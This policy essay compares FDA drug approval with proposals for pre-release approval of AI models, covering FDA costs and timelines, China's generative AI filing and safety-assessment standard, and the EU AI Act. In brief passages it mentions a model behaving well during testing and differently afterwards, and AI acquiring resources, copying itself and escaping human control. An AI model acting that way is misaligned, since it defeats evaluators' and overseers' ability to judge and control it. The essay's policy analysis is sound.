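A company first tests a candidate drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an Investigational New Drug application. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless FDA objects, according to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*. Reviewers who see a problem can impose a clinical hold, which stops all or part of the trial until the company answers their concerns. They normally try to settle the matter with the company first, and they can give the order by telephone, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*.

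Human trials have three phases, which may overlap (*21 C.F.R. Subpart B*). In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and look for toxic effects. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 repeats this with many more patients, usually comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche et al., 2024) estimates the length, cost and success rate of each stage from trial contracts and FDA records covering 2000 to 2018.

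| Stage | Length | People per trial | Company's spending | Chance of reaching the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | None | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 51 | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | 235 | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 630 | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 months | None | $2.6 million | 88% |

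Because the phases overlap, the whole sequence takes just under ten years. Multiplying the chances of success at each phase gives a candidate about a one in twelve chance of getting from animal testing to the market. For candidates that reach human trials, the chance is about one in eight.

The review begins when the company submits its results. FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within six months if the drug has priority, or ten months if it doesn't. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the median approval times in fiscal year 2025 were eight and twelve months, which match the targets plus the 60 days. Of the applications filed the year before, FDA approved 76 percent of the priority ones and 68 percent of the standard ones at the first attempt. A company that fails can fix the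 problems and apply again, but a major resubmission usually adds another six months.

The FDA meets most of its deadlines, but a staffing problem can quickly cause it to miss more. It missed 11 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent, according to a bank's count reported in *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025).

### What the trials cost and what the wait costs

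Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the average drug that reaches the market costs its developer $172.7 million in direct spending. Adding spending on failed candidates raises this to $515.8 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million.

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane et al., 2025) estimates a median development cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019. Excluding two expensive drugs lowers the mean to $950 million. In the median case, direct spending was $150 million, the cost of capital added $43 million, and failures added the remaining $515 million.

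FDA's review accounts for little of the direct spending. Since October 2026, the agency has charged $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

Waiting for FDA's decision costs a company more than the fee, because it has already spent its money and can't sell the drug yet. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures for each stage imply that the amount a successful drug must earn back has reached about $700 million by the time the company applies, counting failures and the return investors have forgone. They put that return at 11 percent a year, so another 16 months adds about 16 percent, or $110 million. That is roughly an eighth of the $879.3 million. Laboratory work, trials and failures make up nearly all the rest. This estimate leaves out the sales a company loses because its patent keeps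 running during the review.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the main cost of drug approval lies in the experiments that come before the decision. Companies run many of these experiments because the regulator demands them. Slow officials are therefore not the main reason drug development is expensive, and the fee alone understates the cost of regulation.

Drug companies can bear the approval process partly because a patent stops rivals from selling the same molecule in the meantime. Foreign companies also need the FDA's approval to reach American customers, so a domestic company doesn't lose its home market to a competitor with a laxer regulator. AI developers have neither protection, at least when a rival publishes its model's weights.

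### Delayed drugs and dangerous ones

Congress built the system in stages, usually after a disaster. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not block them before they went on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and a 1938 law required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

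Thalidomide tested that law. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave this sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence was incomplete. The company had still given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for "trials", which did not require permission then. In 1962 Congress required companies to get permission for human trials and to prove that their drugs work. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not respond.

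Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law. It found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. Part of the fall probably had other causes. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules.

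The thalidomide case and Peltzman's study concern different rules. Kelsey blocked thalidomide using the power over safety that FDA had held since 1938, while Peltzman measured the effect of Congress's later requirement that drugs be proven effective. Most proposals for AI would test only for danger, so his result is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

An AI regulator who looked only at danger and ignored effectiveness, though, would have no way to accept more risk from a very useful model. FDA accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill, because it knows what the patient stands to gain. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict the statistical test should be for different diseases. FDA's usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does nothing.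 They thought a chance of 24 to 28 percent would serve pancreatic cancer patients better, but that the usual standard was slightly too loose for prostate cancer.

Delay still does harm that few people notice. A patient who dies because a drug was approved two years late rarely knows it, while newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, so officials have reason to be too cautious. Sexton (2026) supports mandatory AI vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, but concedes that the FDA can take years or even decades to act. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

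Evidence from the 1990s, when the FDA sped up its reviews, suggests that patients gained on balance. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe cost no more than 56,000. However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the paper's data. Both findings could be right, since faster reviews may help most patients even if decisions rushed to meet a deadline are worse.

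### Evidence and trust

The strongest argument for requiring approval is that it produces evidence nobody would otherwise pay for. A company has little reason to spend $89 million on phase 3 trials that might discredit its own product. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually sets a higher standard for launch than the company would, so the company tests more, and in the way the regulator wants. Newer drugs also earn more than older ones, so even a rich company wants a good reputation with the regulator that will decide on its next drug.

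This leverage weakens once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008 on condition of further research. Five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. An AI law that let developers release first and test afterwards could lead to similarly low compliance.

Approval can also make a market work better for sellers. Suppose a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient and costs $60 to develop and make, while a useless one is worth nothing and costs $10. Patients can't tell them apart. If half the drugs on sale work, a patient will pay at most $50, so the maker of the good drug loses money and quits. Eventually only useless drugs remain and nobody buys them. Now suppose a regulator removes enough useless drugs that more than 60 percent of those left work. Patients will then pay more than $60, and the good drug is worth making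 again. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), and Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff applied related reasoning to regulators in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010).

The argument from trust is weaker for AI. A business can try a model on its own work in an afternoon and switch if it's disappointed. The business can't easily tell, though, whether the model will leak data or quietly damage its code, so a hospital or a bank might well pay more for a model that a credible tester had cleared. But if a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims won't be customers, and customers' confidence in the model has little bearing on that harm. The argument from evidence applies much better to AI, because developers release new models so often that they would be back in front of the regulator within months.

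### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, asked which features of the drug industry make approval possible and whether AI shares them. They think the two most serious obstacles are that regulators might not be able to enforce the rules and that there is no settled measure of catastrophic risk from AI.

Drug reviewers mostly know what to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate from a trial how often a drug causes it. For AI, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many possible harms, and there may be others that nobody has thought of yet. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis,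 which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

This objection is hard to answer for AI in general, but it is weaker if the regulator tests for only a few known dangers, such as help with breaking into networks. Even then the results can be unclear, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

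Another difficulty is that customers can alter an AI model after release, so the regulator has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. By contrast, a pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, so results from thousands of patients can be combined.

The FDA faces a milder version of this problem. In fiscal year 2025 it received 3,454 requests from companies to change how they make approved drugs, compared with 157 applications for new drugs. Companies must wait for permission to make the more important changes, which the FDA aims to decide on within four months, but they can make the others without waiting. An AI law could divide updates in the same way, although four months would be far too long and no such rule could control what people do with published weights.

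Another difference is that an AI model can do harm before its release, while a failed drug that is never sold does not harm the public. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. Drug regulation already has a check at about the right point, because a company needs permission to begin human trials long before it can sell a drug. The equivalent for AI would be a check before heavy internal use.

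Drug regulation also involves people outside the regulator. Doctors prescribe drugs, insurers pay only for listed ones, and hospitals see the trials taking place. By contrast, companies that build products on AI models often know little about how the developer made them, and developers share few details of their own tests. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States also has more than 60,000 bank examiners and nothing comparable for AI. They see some advantages for an AI regulator. Large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators can notice them, and few companies can afford them. But a developer could move to a country with weaker rules, and its models could still endanger people in the United States.

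They don't conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA took more than half a century to move from removing bad drugs to requiring proof that new ones work, and its methods improved as medicine and statistics did. They think regulators could learn what to measure through lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting. Incident reporting could serve the same purpose as reports of drug side effects. Regulators might also learn to use stand-ins for the outcome they care about, as the FDA does when it approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer.

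Carpenter and Ezell also give a reason to doubt that the country with the weakest rules always wins. Europe long had looser drug regulation than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard.

Learning gradually how to regulate AI is risky because, as some of its advocates admit, the worst AI accidents might be impossible to recover from. The FDA learned from disasters that killed or injured thousands of people, but the country was still able to pass a better law afterward. AI regulators can't count on being able to do the same, or on having fifty years to learn.

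### Paying for faster reviews

FDA used to approve drugs much more slowly. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return FDA promised to meet deadlines. The median approval time for new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002).

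FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that the fees covered 77 percent of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on drug review in fiscal year 2025. The whole budget supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. About 80 percent of the fee money is meant to come from annual charges on products already on sale, and 20 percent from new applications. FDA pools the money, so a company isn't paying directly for its own review. Congress also requires FDA to keep spending a minimum amount of public money on drug review.

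CAISI, by comparison, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. If the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI split that equally, each would pay $20 million, which is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Given how much a developer can lose from a month's delay, paying $20 million would be well worth it if it shortened the review by even a day.

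Fees needn't burden newcomers either. The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug and exempts most drugs for rare diseases from it. Such waivers and exemptions covered more than 40 percent of applications in 2025, measured in full-fee equivalents.

Money won't produce testers straight away, however. The FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer jobs it created in 2025 to handle extra work. An AI office would compete for the same small group of experts with the companies it tests, which pay very well.

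The small number of companies that would pay fees is a bigger worry. FDA collects annual fees on about 2,800 products, so it can risk annoying any one company. An AI office that depended on fees from five developers could lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped releasing models in the United States. A larger share of public money would reduce that risk.

Fees set by law are still safer than letting each developer hire its own auditor. Sexton worries that private auditors could become "rubber stamps" for the companies that pay them, though he also warns that the White House could interfere with a government office that had power over releases.

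The fees have probably helped the drug approval system survive politically. Congress has renewed them every five years since 1992, under presidents of both parties, and the current law runs until September 2027. Companies want the renewal because their reviews would slow down without it. The drawback is that FDA works out its targets in talks with the industry, patients' groups and others, which gives the industry a chance to press for faster reviews every five years.

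### Which parts of the timetable would carry over

Critics are right that approval would be too slow for AI if it followed FDA's actual timetable. Even a priority review takes eight months, twice the average lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones. At the growth rate METR measured, rivals' models would be handling tasks nearly five times as long by the end of the review.

But more than eight of the ten years come before the company applies, and most of that time has no equivalent in AI. Drug researchers have to recruit patients and then wait for the disease to get better or worse, while AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and have results within days. The exception is research on how people use a model, such as whether it helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, which still takes months. A regulator that required such a study before every release would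 make AI companies wait for human trials, the slowest part of the drug system.

The review itself could be much shorter for AI. FDA's reviewers have to work through a very large file at the end, while AI testers could start during the developer's internal testing and have most of their results before the proposed release date. The 60-day check for completeness could also happen during internal testing. A failed review would be harder to speed up, because the developer might have to retrain the model and submit it again.

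Legal procedure could cause more delay than the tests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that an approval system could survive challenges in American courts if Congress passed a new law to create it, but warns that the usual federal rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. If a regulator needed two years to change a test, the test would miss newer dangers, but if it could change the test at any time, developers wouldn't know what they had to pass.

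The 30-day wait before human trials is the step most worth copying. A developer would file its evidence and could release the model after 30 days unless the regulator objected. This would limit the delay, and might add almost no delay if the 30 days overlapped with internal testing.

A 30-day check would be faster than FDA approval mainly because it would gather less evidence, with nothing like a phase 3 trial. It could catch a model that plainly helps people attack power stations, but it couldn't give the public the confidence that a trial with hundreds of patients does.

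It would also bring back the weakness in the 1938 law. A short-staffed office will let through untested models if applications are approved automatically at the deadline, and will hold up every developer in the queue if they aren't. Kelsey got around the old deadline by repeatedly finding the thalidomide application incomplete for more than a year. AI testers would also need some power to pause the deadline, and unless the law limited the grounds for using it, a developer told to expect 30 days could wait as long as thalidomide's manufacturer did.

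## China's filing requirement for generative AI

Since August 2023, China has made AI developers wait for permission before release, as drug companies do. No American law requires this of AI developers. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the service and file the results with the country's internet regulator. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Chinese developers kept releasing strong models under the rule, which makes it the best evidence so far on whether pre-release checks necessarily cripple an AI industry. However, the check is mostly for banned content in a model's answers and barely covers the dangers that worry supporters of strict rules elsewhere.

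### How a filing duty became an approval

The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilization" to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms. These phrases come from a 2018 rule on forums, blogs, chat groups and similar services, and they are broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

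The article doesn't mention a licence. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record, and a 2022 rule let platforms file their recommendation algorithms up to ten working days after launch. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that regulators then turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and agreed with "core socialist values". Loesel writes for a Florida think tank that opposes such controls, but the regulator's own notices fit his account. An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so officials can keep a new model off the market by not issuing a number.

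A company applies through the cyberspace office of its province or city, and the national regulator completes the filing. Businesses that only connect their app to a model someone else has filed can use an easier process, called registration, which the local office handles alone.

### The safety assessment

The current test is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have little chance of getting a filing number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body.

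The company starts with the training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and filters everything that remains. People who label data for safety training must pass an exam, and a reviewer must approve every safety label.

The company also writes the questions used to test its model. The main question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, and the company must update it monthly. Two smaller banks must contain at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it weekly. It then draws samples and checks them.

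| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
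| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under the requirement in the last row, a model that avoids politics altogether would fail. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

Finally, the company checks the service around the model. It needs a channel for complaints and enough staff to monitor the output. Users must be able to opt out of training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu. The company must also suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content.

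Only eight of the standard's 31 risks come under "socialist core values", although critics often describe the Chinese system as a political test. Those eight include terrorism, pornography and false information as well as subversion and separatism. Nine other risks concern discrimination. The remaining fourteen cover commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. A company's test must include at least 400 questions on socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. But the company chooses the topics of at least 870 of its 2,000 questions, and officials may well care most about the political ones.

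The pass mark would be far too low for a catastrophic risk. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern one type of risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent. Such a pass mark may be tolerable for defamation, since the company can catch some bad answers later with its keyword list, but it would be useless for instructions on making a pathogen, where a single accurate answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

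### Approvals, waiting times and delays

The number of approvals has grown every year. The table combines the regulator's latest totals with figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Period | New services filed | Total at the end | New apps registered locally |
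| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 to end of 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not available |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 (total by year-end) |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 |

The pace also picked up during 2026. The regulator completed 48 filings in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 133 in September and October.

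Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving each applicant individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). This figure is self-reported, covers only one city, and probably leaves out the time companies spend preparing. But Beijing had 325 filed services by late October (Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)), about a quarter of the national total.

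At the rate of progress METR measured, if only one developer had to wait two months to release a model, the length of tasks its rivals' models could complete would grow by nearly half in that time. Chinese developers don't face this problem at home because their domestic rivals must also file, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China. The rule therefore meets the condition that rivals be covered, at least within the Chinese consumer market.

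The wait also seems to apply mainly to new services. After an important update, the standard requires the company to repeat the safety assessment in-house, but it doesn't mention waiting for the regulator again. Chinese developers update their models constantly, yet the regulator recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the 133 new filings could be new versions of old services. But if most updates do go straight to users, the two-month wait mainly delays the launch of new services rather than the release of every model.

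Nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate, because the regulator announces which services complete filing but doesn't list those it rejects or leaves waiting. The best-known delay is that of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones. It reached American users in October 2024, but China didn't clear it until July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba reported as Apple's local partners (Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October, Tim Cook, Apple's chairman, said a test version would follow in China that month, according to The News International's *Tim Cook announces major Apple Intelligence update for China* (2026).

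Apple received Chinese clearance 21 months after the American launch, compared with the FDA's median of a year for a standard drug. Some of that time must have gone into finding partners and adapting the product, and trade tensions probably added to the delay. The case is therefore better evidence of how China can treat a foreign company than of how long Chinese companies wait.

### What the rule leaves out

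Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out that this excludes research and internal use. A developer can therefore use a new model indefinitely to write code or design its successor without telling the Cyberspace Administration. Services offered only to users outside the mainland are also exempt.

The filing requirement is harder to apply when a company's customers are businesses. The standard counts a company that sells access through a programming interface as a service provider, so selling to businesses doesn't automatically exempt it. A customer that builds a public app on the model must at least register the app. If the customer uses the model only for its own staff, the exclusion for internal use probably applies.

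The Measures don't mention published weights. The standard defines a generative AI service as answering the public's questions with a model, which is different from posting weights on a website. A Chinese developer can apparently publish weights worldwide without a filing, although it needs one to run a chatbot on the same model in China. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) lists DeepSeek among the filed services, but that filing covers the service and gives the regulator no way to recall the weights.

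These gaps make the rule much less burdensome for developers. During the two-month wait, a company can improve the model, sell it abroad and publish its weights. The gaps also make the rule nearly useless against a dangerous model, because criminals anywhere could get the model while its developer was still waiting to offer it to the public in China.

### Growth under the rule

A government research institute estimated that China's AI industry grew by 40 percent in 2025, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to the industry newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026). The part of the industry that makes models and their software frameworks nearly tripled. In the first half of 2026, AI companies in Beijing alone raised more than 95 billion yuan, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95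 Billion Yuan in Financing*, 2026).

These figures seem inconsistent with the claim that requiring any approval before release destroys an industry, but they don't show how fast China's industry would have grown without the rule. Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. A shortage of advanced chips is a likelier cause than the filing system, which doesn't delay training, research or the publication of weights.

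China's filing requirement is much weaker evidence that a stricter rule would be feasible. Checking answers against a list of banned content is quick, and a company can prepare for it by training the model on similar questions. The two months for the Chinese test are a poor guide to how long a serious test for biological danger would take, especially if it needed a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported.

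Testing capacity has apparently kept up with demand, since the companies do most of the testing and the local offices check it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard they test against. This gives the government expertise it might otherwise lack, but it also makes the regulator dependent on the companies in the way Anderljung and colleagues feared. CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly developers release new versions.

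China's government can, however, order a product off the market without fearing a long court fight. In July 2026, regulators announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026)). At the end of June, there were only 988 filed services and 598 registered apps, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Even if all of these were among the offenders, more than 12,000 of the products had neither a filing nor a registration of their own. Some may not have needed one, but many small products seem to reach the public without passing through the system.

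The rule has survived in large part because of Chinese politics. A developer there can't wait for an election to bring a friendlier government, and it has little hope of persuading a court that "social mobilization" is too vague. Local officials also have reasons to keep approving models. Beijing's government presented its number of filed models, which ranked first in the country, as an achievement, so an office that blocked too many applicants would damage its own record. An American regulator would have to give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court. Developers might trust it more as a result, but it would need clearer criteria than China's.

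### The burden on small companies

A company with a million users and one with a thousand must write the same number of test questions, so the small one does more work per user. The minimum checks are fairly modest. A company whose model handles only text has to judge about 5,600 items by hand: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At a minute each, this takes one person about 93 hours. Documenting the sources of the training data, filtering all of it and keeping the question banks up to date probably take much more work.

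Small companies can avoid most of this by building on a filed model. In the first ten months of 2026, apps that took this route outnumbered services that completed a full filing. New companies also keep entering the market. China gained 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. That number must include many tiny firms, since the government institute counted only about 6,600 AI companies nationwide.

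There is little sign that the filing requirement keeps people from starting AI businesses. It may still discourage them from training their own models, because renting one from Alibaba or DeepSeek avoids both the cost of training and the harder filing. However, few small firms would try to train a frontier model anyway because of the cost, and no published figures separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of cost.

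### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The government has extended the system to new products instead of replacing it. The 2025 standard added detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. It also covers models that run on a phone, where the regulator can't watch the traffic. These phones need a built-in safety module with a keyword list that updates whenever the phone goes online. The first seven phone-based services completed filing in July 2026, and three more followed in September and October.

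In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules for AI companions, services that imitate a human personality. Providers must set safety requirements for every stage from deployment to shutdown, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported. The rules took effect in July, and one AI companion completed filing in the autumn.

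### Severe risks

The standard's 31 risk types do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. An official could perhaps stretch "endangering national security" or the catch-all for illegal content to cover bomb-making instructions. But the standard tests whether answers contain forbidden material, not whether a model can break into a network on its own, so a model with that ability might easily pass if its answers avoided such material.

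The Chinese government is nonetheless aware of such dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces official concern to a safety framework published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024. The framework covered the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

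Those frameworks set out principles, but developers don't have to pass a test based on them before release. The guidelines on AI agents that the regulator issued with other bodies in May 2026 are more practical. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" among the risks. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These are continuing duties to improve, and they have no pass mark like the 90 percent one for content.

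Other work could lead to a real test. Authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in 2026, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the concerns. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by people at Chinese universities and institutes, goes much further. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with limits set in advance. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, but the recommendation is not binding.

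On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a similar policy of its own, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and has an internal procedure for approving releases, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy is the first of the Chinese measures described here that would check for severe dangers before release. But it is voluntary, and DeepSeek could drop it as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

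A binding rule would probably have to come from new legislation or a new standard. China still has no general AI law, though its planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up work on one (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The government could add a test for dangerous capabilities to the filing process instead of building a new approval system. The test would still come too late for models whose developers publish the weights before filing, unless the law also required them to file first.

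## The EU's AI Act and the cost of compliance

The EU's AI Act covers the severe dangers that China's filing test mostly omits. Developers must evaluate their most advanced models, reduce the risks they find and notify the authorities, but they can then release the models without waiting for permission. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

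### Duties without an approval

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before its model enters the market, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses this risk. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission can add other models on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

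Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must then give new reasons, so the designation could easily outlast the model's time at the frontier.

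The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it using up-to-date methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the developer must assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

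The safety chapter singles out four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and writes a report. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should have the report by the day of release, although a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and the full report up to 15 working days later. The office doesn't have to read the report before the model is released. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

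Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have now signed. The Act still binds those that haven't.

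The Act's main weakness is that developers judge their own models. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their complaint seems right. Chinese companies also test their own models, but an official checks the results before launch.

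### Powers to inspect, fine and withdraw

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026 for a year, it would total $67 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is close to the upper estimate of what Anthropic would lose in a quarter if it alone had to release its models a month late. The maximum fine is large enough to matter, but the expected fine is much smaller if the Commission rarely brings a case.

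Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined. The Commission has to justify removing a model, usually when customers already depend on it, whereas an approval regime would require the developer to show that the model was safe enough to release. A recall also can't remove copies of published weights.

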